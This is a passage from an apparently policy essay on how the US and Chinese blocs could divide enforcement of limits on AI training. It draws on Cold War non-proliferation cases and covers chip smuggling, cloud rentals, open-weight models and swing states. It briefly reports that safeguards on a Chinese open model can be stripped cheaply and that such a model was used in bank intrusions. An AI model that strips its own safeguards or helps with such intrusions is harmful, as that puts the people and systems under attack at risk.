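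South Korea is a better example of coercion. President Richard Nixon announced the withdrawal of an American army division in 1970, and South Korea responded by starting a secret nuclear weapons programme. It arranged to buy a French reprocessing plant that could extract plutonium for bombs from used reactor fuel. According to Verdier, American officials threatened to stop supplying fuel and equipment for a reactor under construction, and promised to keep troops in the country. South Korea dropped the purchase, ratified the NPT in 1975 and ended the programme in 1976. But President Jimmy Carter's later proposal to withdraw all American ground forces may have revived South Korean interest in nuclear weapons. Breaches of the inspection rules continued into the early 1980s.

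Taiwan took far longer to stop, although it was small, isolated and dependent on American protection. It started a weapons programme in 1967 and bought a Canadian reactor that could yield at least ten kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium a year. The American embassy had reported Taiwan's intentions in June 1966, but the State Department still saw no firm evidence of a weapons plan several years later. In the early 1970s Washington persuaded West Germany to block the sale of a reprocessing plant. In 1974 Central Intelligence Agency analysts estimated that Taiwan could build a device in about five years.

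President Gerald Ford's administration then demanded an end to the programme, and Taiwan promised not to develop nuclear weapons. Kissinger told the American ambassador not to express satisfaction with the promise. Under Carter, inspectors discovered openings in the reactor through which staff could have removed material unseen. Taiwan accepted strict new limits, but in 1978 American officials found a secret uranium enrichment programme and shut it down. In the 1980s Taiwan again experimented with plutonium and began building another laboratory. The United States learned the full extent of the work from Chang Hsien-yi, deputy director of the research institute, who defected. It then forced Taiwan to close the reactor by threatening to withhold the heavy water it ran on.

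Lanoszka credits American intelligence more than sanctions for the final result. Taiwan repeatedly promised to stop, and Washington could enforce those promises only because it kept finding out that Taiwan had broken them. For most of this period American officials were also trying to improve relations with China, which gave them another reason to be strict with Taiwan. Even with this motive and strong leverage, the United States needed about twenty years to stop an ally determined to continue.

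### Soviet allies

Soviet allies considered nuclear weapons less often than American allies did. About thirty states have at least considered them since 1945, and Lanoszka counts more than half of these as aligned with the United States. Only three had defence alliances with the Soviet Union: China, North Korea and Romania. By the 1970s, five of America's fourteen NATO allies had considered the bomb, compared with one of seven members of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet alliance in Eastern Europe.

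There are too few cases to conclude that Moscow restrained its allies better than Washington did, and Eastern European countries were also poorer than most of NATO and had Soviet forces nearby. Historians know less about Soviet methods because the archives are harder to use. Verdier says that these countries went without nuclear weapons in return for Soviet nuclear protection, although most had little freedom to refuse.

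Moscow's most serious failures were China and North Korea, which both built nuclear weapons. China did so less than fifteen years after signing its alliance with the Soviet Union. Washington likewise failed to stop its two strongest European allies, Britain and France. Lanoszka notes that France had none of the economic or technological weaknesses that the Americans could have exploited. A superpower seems to have the least leverage over the allies most capable of building nuclear weapons themselves.

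Romania complicates the account of Soviet control because it was a Soviet ally and an NPT member throughout its nuclear weapons programme. It signed the treaty in 1968 and ratified it in 1970. In September 1975 a senior Romanian official, Ilie Verdet, told a Chinese vice-premier that "many treaties remained just blank pieces of paper", according to minutes that the historian Eliza Gheorghe found in the Romanian archives and cites in Gavin and colleagues. Lanoszka's list dates the weapons programme to 1985–90.

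Romania's nuclear programme ended soon after the 1989 revolution, so its end is poor evidence of Soviet restraint. Although Romania formally belonged to the Soviet bloc, it acted partly like a swing state, building the programme through trade with both the West and the East. Gheorghe later developed this kind of bargaining between suppliers into a theory of a nuclear market.

When a patron weakens, its restraint on its allies can disappear. Soviet promises of protection lost credibility in the late 1980s, and Russia withdrew them in 1991. Verdier argues that this led North Korea, Iran and Iraq to speed up their nuclear work. The timing is consistent with Lanoszka's account of how allies respond when they expect their patron to abandon them.

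### Allies too useful to punish

Israel, South Africa and Pakistan all built nuclear weapons while on friendly terms with the United States. Rabinowitz and Miller's study of the three cases (reviewed in Maddux and Macdonald) found that Washington tried and failed to prevent each programme, then asked each government not to test a weapon or announce that it had one. Rabinowitz and Miller regard these deals as a continuation of non-proliferation policy, because a secret bomb was less likely to provoke neighbours into building their own.

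The deals may well have limited the damage, but they also show how much Washington would tolerate from an ally. Macdonald notes that it could have refused to sell Israel F-4 fighters unless Israel signed the NPT, or imposed heavier sanctions, and suspects that Washington would have gone further against less valuable allies. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, the Americans needed Pakistan's help. Harold Brown, Carter's defence secretary, said at the time that they still objected to Pakistan's nuclear programme but would "set that aside for the time being". The Reagan administration kept up full military aid to Pakistan, and the aid continued until 1990.

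Washington didn't want Pakistan to have a bomb, so it would have given up little advantage by being strict. But from 1979 a serious quarrel with Pakistan would have done the United States much more harm, and in the model of light policing, the prospect of enough harm is sufficient reason to be lenient. A superpower can therefore be lenient about a weapon it sincerely doesn't want its ally to have.

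The historian Leopoldo Nuti, another reviewer, thinks this pattern was general. He accepts that both superpowers wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, but argues that they put their main strategic interests first when the two aims conflicted. In the late 1950s, for instance, the United States chose to share some nuclear weapons with its NATO allies to hold the alliance together. A congressional committee inspecting American bases in Europe in 1960 found that US control over some of these weapons was dangerously weak.

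Moscow behaved in much the same way towards India, which was a friend but not a formal ally. In 1967–68 Indian criticism of the NPT annoyed Soviet officials because it might encourage West Germany to stay out. By the time India tested its device in 1974, West Germany had committed to the treaty, and a nuclear India could help balance China. The Soviet Union did not criticise the test. Nuti takes this example from a study by Balazs Szalontai, who concluded that Soviet policy on India's programme followed specific strategic aims more than a general principle.

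Nuti also disputes why the superpowers started to collude. He thinks the Soviet Union's new ability to strike the United States mattered more than trouble with France and China. Once each could destroy the other, both wanted to stabilise Europe, and Moscow above all wanted to keep nuclear weapons away from West Germany. If he is right, the superpowers cooperated mainly because an ally's bomb could draw them into a war that would destroy them both, and less because they had learned that armed allies were troublesome.

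Nuti's examples don't refute Coe and Vaynman's theory, which doesn't require a superpower to be strict in every case. But they make the small number of nuclear states weaker evidence that the superpowers policed their allies reliably. A patron that enforces the rules only until an ally becomes important will build up a good record in quiet years but enforce them poorly in a crisis.

More recent events support Nuti. Russia and China used to support American efforts to restrain Iran and North Korea, but they now block many of them, according to the Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* (2026). Russia began buying weapons from both countries for its war in Ukraine. China has called for lighter sanctions on North Korea since 2018, and its imports of Iranian oil are more than double their pre-2020 level. The United States contributed to the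 breakdown by leaving the nuclear deal with Iran in 2018. It would be unwise to expect Beijing to police a useful partner's AI projects more strictly than it now polices the Iranian and North Korean nuclear programmes.

### How much carries over to AI

The Cold War shows that two hostile governments can each restrain many of their own allies over decades, without joint raids or much trust. It also supports using chips as leverage. Lanoszka found that allies were most vulnerable when they needed technology from their patron, and most countries that want advanced AI need American chips. However, his findings about troops suggest that a sudden cut-off, like the American order on Fable 5, could push an ally to build its own models.

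The Cold War blocs were tighter than today's. West Germany and South Korea relied heavily on American protection and could lose it by defying Washington. The United States still has most of those alliances, but China has no equivalent of the Warsaw Pact. Its main influence over partner countries comes from trade, loans and technology, and losing a Chinese cloud contract doesn't expose a government to invasion. The American alliances were made to deter an attack, and an ally may think it unreasonable for the United States to threaten to withdraw protection over a start-up's training run.

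Nuclear programmes also gave enforcers more time and more clues than an AI project would. Taiwan needed a reactor, heavy water, uranium and a reprocessing plant, and it had to import most of them. Even so, American intelligence needed an insider to learn how far the work had gone. Iraq hid a programme with 7,000 employees from inspectors for nearly a decade. The imagined AI firm needs only 20,000 chips and a hundred days. Its staff can then copy the finished model onto a few disks, which they could not do with plutonium.

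In Verdier's model, building a bomb always costs something, and that cost helps persuade a country to give it up. But an advanced AI model can earn money, so its net cost, *c*, may be negative. If *c* falls from 4 to −3 in the earlier example, the minimum reward for giving up the project rises from 4 to 11. The NPT offered its members peaceful nuclear technology in return for restraint, but AI companies often want to build the same model that worries the enforcers. Enforcers could make restraint cheaper by banning only a few dangerous abilities and leaving the rest of the business alone.

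A nuclear ban on everyone else suited the two superpowers because they kept their own weapons. The NPT obliged them to negotiate towards disarmament, and other members have complained at every review conference that they have not disarmed. A limit that applied only to third-party AI projects would give Washington and Beijing a similar advantage, and so a similar reason to enforce it, but it would also cause similar resentment. A limit that also covered American and Chinese companies would be fairer, but each government would have to give up the kind of advantage it kept under the NPT.

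The superpowers' motives towards their allies might also be different for AI. An ally with a nuclear bomb could ignore its patron's wishes or pull it into a war, whereas an allied company with a powerful model might sell it to the patron's armed forces. Washington had its own reasons to fear a West German bomb but may see a strong German AI company as a gain, unless its model is dangerous enough to frighten both superpowers. Miller observes that American nuclear policy usually became stricter after a shock, such as the Chinese test in 1964 or the Indian test in 1974. AI policy could follow the same pattern, but by the time a disaster leads to stricter enforcement, the model that caused it may already have spread.

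In the cases where Washington succeeded, it could also put pressure on the sellers, because they were American allies. Taiwan bought its reactor from Canada and tried to buy a reprocessing plant from West Germany, and South Korea turned to France. By contrast, an AI developer in an allied country can rent chips from a Chinese cloud company or start from a Chinese model, which leaves American officials with power over only part of the project.

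## Projects that cross the line between blocs

Divided enforcement needs a rule for which superpower must deal with each project. Any sensible rule works if the developer, the chips and the data centre are all in one bloc. But a developer in one country can rent chips over the internet from a company in a second country, and the chips may be in a third.

### One training run under four rules

Suppose that a company registered in Shanghai wants to train a model above the agreed ceiling. It rents 20,000 Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre, and the cloud company that runs the data centre is Singaporean. The superpowers could assign the run by where the data centre stands, where the developer is registered, who supplied the chips or who owns the cloud. Here the four rules lead to four different governments:

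| Rule | Government responsible | How a developer could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Location of the data centre | Malaysia | Rent machines in another country |
| Registration of the developer | China | Set up a subsidiary abroad |
| Supplier of the chips | United States | Use Huawei chips |
| Owner of the cloud | Singapore | Rent from another provider |

Location is a common basis for jurisdiction over data centres, according to *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), a review of 775 data centres outside the United States. A state may regulate conduct that happens on its territory or has substantial effects there, and its police can enter buildings there. But assigning enforcement by location would leave neither superpower responsible for a data centre in Malaysia, which belongs to neither bloc.

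A state may also regulate its own citizens and companies when they act abroad. Beijing could order the managers in Shanghai to stop. But if they had set up a subsidiary in Singapore to sign the contract, a rule based only on company registers would assign the run to Singapore. The American chip rule of November 2026 avoids this problem because it depends on where a customer's ultimate parent has its headquarters. It also requires data centres and chip exporters to investigate who owns their customers, directly or indirectly, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

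Assigning the run to the bloc that designed its chips would put it under Washington's authority, and Washington could threaten to withhold future chips. This rule leaves the fewest projects unassigned, because nearly every advanced AI chip has an American or a Chinese designer.

If a run belongs to the home country of the cloud's owner, this one belongs to Singapore. Singapore has close ties to Washington, but BIS now lists it among the countries from which chips may be diverted to China, so it is a doubtful member of an American bloc. In most other cases this rule would favour the United States. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, attributes about 80 per cent of the world's advanced AI compute to cloud providers with American headquarters. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* describes such operators as "hooks" that give their home state jurisdiction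 over data centres abroad, but cautions that jurisdiction over a data centre doesn't necessarily give the state control of it.

The November rule combines two of these tests. American officials claim authority because the chips depend on American technology, and they use it when the customer is Chinese. This would cause trouble if the superpowers assigned projects by developer, because the customer's nationality would be both Washington's reason to step in and Beijing's reason to tell it to stay out.

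Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, is a real case that comes close to the example. It has bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia hardware, and in October 2026 it had a large data centre under construction in Kota Tinggi, Malaysia (pictured in Garekar, 2026, *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*). American prosecutors allege that it had customers in China, some with ties to the Chinese military (The Korea Times, 2026, *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China*). The United States has led the case under its export law, and Malaysia and Singapore have mostly deferred to it. Malaysia's trade minister told data-centre operators in November to comply with the American rules (AsiaOne, 2026, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*). Singapore said it does not condone companies that use their links to the country to break other countries'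 laws (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*).

### Gaps and overlaps

A gap is a project for which neither superpower is responsible, and an overlap is a project that both claim. The Malaysian run is a gap if responsibility depends on location. It becomes an overlap if each superpower uses the rule that suits it, with Washington claiming the run because of the chips and Beijing because of the developer.

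When both governments want a run stopped, an overlap can be an advantage. Suppose each would stop it with a probability of 0.6, independently of the other. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.4² = 0.84.

But each government may put in less effort because it expects the other to act. If each one's chance of stopping the run falls to 0.3, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7² = 0.51, which is lower than if one government were solely responsible and tried properly.

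Overlaps are more dangerous when the governments disagree about the project. Washington might tell the Singaporean cloud company to cut off its Chinese customer. Beijing might see this as an attack on a Chinese business and help the customer finish the training run in China on Huawei chips. The model would still be built, and the two governments would have a new dispute.

Gaps cause less friction, so they may last longer. They also make light policing easier. If a promising firm trains in Japan, an American official who doesn't want to close it has to break the agreement. If the firm moves its training run to a data centre in a country outside both blocs, the official can leave it alone and truthfully say the agreement doesn't cover the run.

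### Smuggled chips

American leverage over chips depends on knowing who has them, and smugglers have taken many into China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that they had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle figure is roughly a third of China's AI compute and would fill 33 data centres of the size in the example.

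Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, reached this figure in two ways. It first added up the chips that had allegedly gone missing on their way to legitimate buyers, about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It lowered that total because some allegations might be false or exaggerated, then raised it on the assumption that only about a quarter of such diversion becomes known. This gave a median of about 530,000. For the second estimate, it multiplied the number of Chinese vendors by the number of chips each sells and added an allowance for companies that arrange their own smuggling, which gave about 700,000.

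The rough agreement is encouraging, but the two calculations are not fully independent, because both rely on press investigations and may count some of the same chips. Two cases also make up nearly 90 per cent of the listed chips, and no court has ruled on either. One is Megaspeed, which had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025. Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI says it is possible that none of the missing 50,000 went to China.

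Other evidence suggests large volumes. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, found 132 listings for banned chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s at the end of 2024, though it called these data patchy and probably unreliable. Customs records are a more independent check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. This sixfold difference is hard to explain by goods in transit or the other innocent reasons why countries often record the same trade differently.

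The largest prosecution concerns servers from Super Micro Computer, an American manufacturer. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to divert servers assembled in the United States, according to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. The indictment concerns about $2.5 billion of equipment, $510 million of which allegedly reached China in April and May 2025 alone. On 8 December prosecutors added a Chinese businessman who allegedly placed orders through his own companies to hide that they were for Megaspeed and customers in China. The Korea Times reported that one of those companies develops parts for Chinese missiles and radar. One defendant is awaiting trial, and two others, including the businessman, are at large.

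Prosecutors say the conspirators showed American inspectors "dummy" servers, replicas of machines already on their way to China. The same trick could fool any chip registry that relies on visits. An auditor who picks 60 identity numbers at random would not notice a missing chip if a dummy had replaced its machine, so the auditor would have to switch on each machine and verify the identity number from the chip itself.

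Sellers can also catch smugglers before delivery. Within two weeks of the March charges, the Justice Department indicted three more people over a plan to send servers to China through a company in Thailand (CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*). Nvidia said its checks had worked and that it had supplied no processors to the would-be smugglers.

The bigger problem for divided enforcement is that the United States and China don't treat smuggling as a shared crime. Selling smuggled chips breaks American law but is legal inside China, as Epoch AI notes. Chinese police have no reason to look for the chips, and Chinese developers have a strong incentive not to declare them. If a dangerous project in Shenzhen runs on smuggled chips, Beijing can still close it, but Washington can't threaten a supplier it doesn't know about. Washington also may not know that the project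 has enough chips to be dangerous.

Smuggling would be less useful to a small third-party project. One Chinese vendor told reporters that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. At 250 chips an order, a developer would need 80 orders to collect 20,000, and each order would add to the risk of detection. A single large order is also risky. One broker's $120 million order for a Chinese appliance company was big enough to trigger an inspection by Nvidia. The evidence so far concerns buyers in China, who have far more money and local help than a criminal group would.

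### Rented chips

Chinese companies can avoid the risks of smuggling by renting chips that stay abroad. In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, was using about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. A month later Tencent agreed to pay $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 Blackwells from a Japanese cloud company. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) describes these cases and says Alibaba and ByteDance have mainly trained their most advanced models on rented chips in South-East Asia. None of this was secret, or illegal under American law, when Tan wrote in May.

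Tan suggests that INF Tech has enough chips to adjust a leading model but far too few to train a new one. Even that many may be a concern under a strict limit. A Blackwell B200 performs about 2.25 × 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers. At the 40 per cent efficiency assumed earlier, INF Tech's 2,300 chips would perform about 1.8 × 10^25 operations in a hundred days, above the level at which the European Union presumes systemic risk. Tencent's 15,000 would perform about 1.2 × 10^26.

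Nobody knows how much compute Chinese companies rent in total. King estimates between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. King got the upper limit by taking the 20 million sold worldwide since 2022 and subtracting sales to China, sales to companies that don't rent out chips, and the capacity that leading American laboratories use. The lower limit comes from press reports of deals, and King thinks the true figure is probably close to it. Even at the lower limit, Chinese companies would be renting about as much compute as Epoch AI thinks they had smuggled.

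Rented chips are easier to police than smuggled ones because they stay where the seller delivered them and the cloud company can cut the customer off. Tan adds that cloud companies say they don't generally monitor what customers run, although they could, and that American intelligence law can compel American providers to hand over information about foreigners abroad. The US government has therefore had some reason to let Chinese companies rent chips, but it gets much less of this information when the cloud company is Singaporean.

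The November rule now makes large rentals to Chinese companies depend on an American licence. A customer would struggle to avoid the threshold of about 760 H100s by splitting a run. Collecting 20,000 of these chips in lots below the threshold would take 27 separate data centres, and connecting them closely enough to train one model would probably make them count as "linked". Hiding the customer may be easier. Tan mentions shell companies that conceal an owner and private networks that disguise a user's location, and says BIS already struggles to enforce its rules on hardware. The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose what people see on shopping sites and social media. The same chips can train a large language model, so a cloud company has to find out what its customer is using them for.

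The rule covers data centres abroad, but Tan explains that selling chips to a company inside the United States isn't an export, which leaves BIS with few tools to control who rents them there. The Remote Access Security Act, which has passed the House, would extend export law to remote access. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* argues that the Senate's version defines cloud services too narrowly. Without such a law, Tan expects Chinese companies to consider moving their rentals to American data centres. That would improve divided enforcement because everything except the developer would be American: the location, the chips and the cloud. Washington could then monitor the run and stop it without asking Malaysia or Singapore.

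### Models that anyone can download

Open-weight models move between blocs without any chip shipments or contracts. In November 2026 the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's China committee published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies that use Chinese models. Their report (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026) concludes that these models are already widely used across the American economy and that much of this use is hard to track. A company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into a product without saying where the model came from.

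Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. The models help with about 80,000 exchanges a day between guests, hosts and the company, and summarise some 250,000 support cases and calls. The food-delivery company DoorDash has approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models. Neither company has paid or signed a commercial agreement with a Chinese developer, according to Prokerala's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Investigators therefore can't trace the models through payments, as they can with chips and cloud contracts.

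If American officials treated Airbnb's system as a project, all four rules would assign it to the United States, because the servers, the company using the model, the chips and probably the cloud are American. But the most important decision was Alibaba's choice to publish the model, Qwen, and only the Chinese government could have prevented that. The US government can now only regulate how American companies use Qwen or ban them from using it.

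The two chairmen's examples are better evidence of how easily models cross between blocs than of how much harm they do, because customer service is not a dangerous use and the chairmen want Congress to support American competitors. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, notes that they compare the models to telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which was cheap but later proved slow and expensive to remove. That comparison is about dependence, but divided enforcement has to deal with models that are dangerous as soon as somebody runs them.

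The chairmen do give some evidence of this danger. In September 2026 an American AI company reported that the newest open model from Zhipu, a Chinese developer, could build complete tools for breaking into computers without help. The model performed about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which the chairmen say was considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Users can remove Zhipu's safeguards for a few thousand dollars in compute. Zhipu is on the US Entity List, but the listing does not stop anyone from downloading its open models.

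Serious attacks across blocs may already have happened. Hackers broke into several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October, and according to public reports they used a Chinese open-source hacking tool with a DeepSeek model. Beijing might police releases lightly when the victims are in a country allied with the United States, as they were here. However, the chairmen also say that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models, which fits what MacCarthy wrote in July.

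### Twenty projects

Even if few projects cross the line, they can decide whether divided enforcement works. Suppose that 20 dangerous projects start in a year. Eight are entirely in each bloc, and the responsible superpower stops each of these with a probability of 95 per cent. The other four cross the line, and each has an even chance of being stopped. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of stopping all 20 is

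0.95^16 × 0.5^4 ≈ 0.44 × 0.0625 ≈ 2.8 per cent.

The table shows how much better enforcement would help, and how many projects would escape on average:

| Stopped within blocs | Stopped across the line | Chance of stopping all 20 | Average number of escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50% | 2.8% | 2.8 |
| 99% | 50% | 5.3% | 2.2 |
| 95% | 80% | 18% | 1.6 |
| 99% | 80% | 35% | 1.0 |

Raising the rate within the blocs to 99 per cent would remove four fifths of the failures there but increase the chance of complete success to only about 5 per cent. Even perfect enforcement within the blocs would increase it to only 6.25 per cent. Raising the cross-border rate to 80 per cent instead would increase it to 18 per cent.

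Stricter domestic policing could also push developers to move their projects across the line between blocs. If the superpowers reach 99 per cent and just one of the 16 domestic projects moves offshore in response, the chance of stopping all 20 falls back to 2.7 per cent, slightly lower than before the improvement.

These probabilities are invented, and nobody has counted how many dangerous projects cross blocs. The result also depends heavily on the assumption that each project is stopped or missed independently. If all four cross-border projects used the same cloud company, a single decision might stop them all. If that decision had an even chance of being made, the chance of stopping every project would be 0.44 × 0.5, or 22 per cent. That chance is the right measure for models that could each cause a catastrophe on their own. For lesser dangers, such as tools for ordinary fraud, the average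 number of projects that escape enforcement is more useful, and better policing at home or across the line reduces it.

### Possible repairs

The simplest fix is a default rule that the two sides agree on in advance. It should assign every project to one superpower, rely on facts that are hard to fake, and favour the government most able to act. No single rule in the table does all of this, but an ordered list comes closer. Each project could go to the superpower whose bloc contains the data centre. If the data centre is outside both blocs, the project would go to the superpower in whose bloc the developer's ultimate parent has its headquarters, and if that is also outside both, to the one whose bloc supplied the chips.

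Under this list, China is responsible for the Malaysian run. It can order a company in Shanghai to stop, but it might not do so if the company is useful to it. Making the United States responsible would create the opposite risk, since American officials might close a harmless project to hold back a Chinese competitor. China seems the better first choice, provided somebody else can act if it doesn't.

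The supplier of the chips could be that somebody. If China had not stopped the run within an agreed time, the duty would pass to the United States. For a run on Huawei chips, the last resort would be China. The time would have to be short. Chips like those in the example reach 10^25 operations in

10^25 ÷ (8 × 10^18) = 1.25 million seconds, or about 14 and a half days.

If the ceiling were at that level and Beijing had ten days to act, Washington would have to learn of the run almost as soon as it started. A hundred-day run could nearly finish in the 90 days that the November rule gives existing data centres.

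Beijing would probably dislike this arrangement because most advanced chips are American, so Washington would be the last resort far more often. Data-centre owners might dislike it too. Tan warns that heavy American checks could push them towards Chinese chips, although China has few to export for now. The threat to withhold supplies also does little to deter a developer who already buys from smugglers.

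A duty to notify would require less of both sides. A government that learned of a cross-border project above the ceiling would tell the other its approximate size, its location and which government it thinks is responsible, without having to reveal its sources. The Soviet warning in 1977 about South Africa's test site worked in much the same way. Suppose that each superpower independently discovers half of all cross-border projects, and that the responsible one stops every project it knows about. Notices would raise the share it stops from 50 to 75 per cent, because it would learn of any project that either side discovered. The chance of stopping all 20 projects would rise from 2.8 to about 14 per cent.

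Some of the necessary information is already collected. Under an American rule in the Federal Register (2026), companies that apply to sell certain advanced chips to China must list remote users that are in China, Russia and several other countries, or that have parent companies there. The harder problem is that a notice can be used against the side that sends it. If Beijing reported a run that used smuggled chips, it would give American prosecutors a lead. If it reported a Chinese company's rented cluster in Malaysia, BIS might cancel the rental even after the company had cut the run to a permitted size. Washington could promise not to use notices in export cases, but Congress would probably object, and Beijing might not believe the promise.

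A notice about an open-weight model is useful only before its release. If Beijing had warned Washington a month before Zhipu published its model, American banks and software companies could have used the time to fix weaknesses. But Zhipu would have had to tell a rival government its plans and perhaps let it test the model. MacCarthy proposes a check that needs no Chinese help. Cloud companies and sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face would be allowed to host foreign open models only after they pass American safety tests. This would keep untested models out of many ordinary businesses, but a criminal could still download them from a Chinese site.

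## States that belong to neither bloc

The training run in Malaysia was hard to assign because Malaysia buys from both superpowers, but neither has authority over it. Several other countries with money, electricity or land for new data centres are in the same position. Each superpower has set up a group that such countries can join, but membership is a poor guide to who would stop a dangerous training run.

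### Pax Silica and the World AI Cooperation Organization

The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure AI supply chains, from minerals and energy to chips. Seven countries signed its declaration at the start: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. By August 2026 it had 25 signatories, according to *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (Kertai, 2026).

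The declaration imposes few obligations on them. The copy published by the Lithuanian government lists shared beliefs, including that economic security requires "reducing excessive dependencies". The Carnegie Endowment (2026) noted in March that the group had attached no licensing rules to its offer of American technology. Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, reports complaints that the initiative is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and that it leaves out Canada and Mexico.

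In June, 35 countries signed a separate statement on AI. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarises it as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. In the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the signatories say they want an approach that "promotes entrepreneurship and innovation". If Washington later asked one of them to close a promising AI firm, its government could fairly object that doing so would contradict the statement it had signed.

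Ten members went further on 15 November 2026 with the San Francisco Declaration, which proposes five working groups, including one on security and resilience. The signatories were the United States, Britain, three Pacific allies (Japan, South Korea and Australia), India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). They called for stronger enforcement of national policies that protect sensitive technology, according to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026). They were concerned with theft, sabotage and hostile control of supply chains, which are different problems from a member's own company training a dangerous model. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) points out that the text creates no treaty obligations or trade bans.

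China's group, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), is a formal international organisation. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, and nine more had joined within about a month. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Russia, Pakistan, Laos, Kazakhstan and Indonesia among the founders, and China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) also lists Brazil, Venezuela, Ethiopia and Cameroon.

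WAICO's stated aims include making AI "beneficial, safe and fair", but its practical work is mostly technical help for poorer countries. Xi promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years. When China ratified the WAICO agreement in November, its foreign ministry said the organisation would focus on cooperation and capacity building in the global South (Mchunu, 2026, *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization, With 38 Founding Members*).

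Neither group is an enforcement body. Neither has inspectors or any announced power to judge a model or order a shutdown.

Kazakhstan is the only country known to have joined both Pax Silica and WAICO. It entered Pax Silica in June, attracted by American interest in its minerals, and WAICO a month later. The State Department then drafted a letter warning the 35 signatories of the AI statement that they would lose their place in the American coalition if they also joined China's, according to *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* (2026). The draft had not gone out by mid-August and could still change (박, 2026, *美, 한국 등 35개국에 "中 AI 진영과 양다리 안돼*). Chinese state media called the plan a "futile geopolitical gamble" (Qi and Yin, 2026, *US AI take-sides push risks tech split*).

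Even if every country obeyed the letter, most countries would still be assigned to neither bloc. The two lists together had about 60 names in August. The European Union signed the Pax Silica declaration as a body, but even counting all its members, at least 100 of the United Nations' 193 members were on neither list. Few of these countries have much compute today, but even one could give a developer a lenient place to operate.

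### What the swing states have

The UAE probably has the most compute at stake. During Trump's visit in May 2025, the US and the UAE announced a planned 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The imagined firm's 20,000 chips need about 30 megawatts, so the finished campus could power about 167 such projects.

American companies will supply most of the UAE's AI infrastructure, and they have already used their position to push out Huawei, a Chinese rival. G42, the leading Emirati AI company, agreed to remove Huawei equipment from its systems before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024. But the UAE has kept its other ties with China, and Carnegie counts it among the traditional American partners that increasingly work with China on AI.

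Saudi Arabia buys from both sides too. Huawei and Alibaba have cloud data centres in Riyadh, while Humain, the state-backed Saudi AI company, has planned 1.9 gigawatts of capacity by 2030, largely with American chips. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department cleared G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Each performs about 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second, so 35,000 of them running for a hundred days at 40 per cent efficiency would perform

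35,000 × (0.4 × 2.5 × 10^15) × (8.64 × 10^6) ≈ 3 × 10^26 operations,

or more than four times the imagined run. A single licence decision can therefore put a swing state well past any ceiling that the superpowers are likely to agree on.

India has a larger market and more engineers than any other swing state. A government programme offers developers subsidised access to more than 38,000 AI chips, and Google has announced a $15 billion data-centre project in the country's south-east. India joined Pax Silica early in 2026, though Carnegie describes American worries about its "deepening technology dependencies" on China. India also wants to develop its own models, which would make the country harder for either superpower to restrain.

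Singapore matters more as a place of business than as a place to train models. In 2024 its digital regulator counted more than 70 data centres with 1.4 gigawatts of capacity. Customers billed in Singapore accounted for 18 per cent of Nvidia's revenue in its 2025 financial year, but less than 2 per cent of its shipments by value went there. An enforcer tracing the chips would therefore need to see Singapore's company records as well as visit its data centres. Singapore is a founding member of Pax Silica, yet its national AI programme built a recent language model for South-East Asia on Alibaba's Qwen.

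Washington watches such choices closely, as Malaysia found in 2025. In May a deputy minister announced that the country would use 3,000 of Huawei's AI chips in a national project, and the minister's office withdrew the statement the next day. Two months later Malaysia began requiring permits for re-exporting American AI chips.

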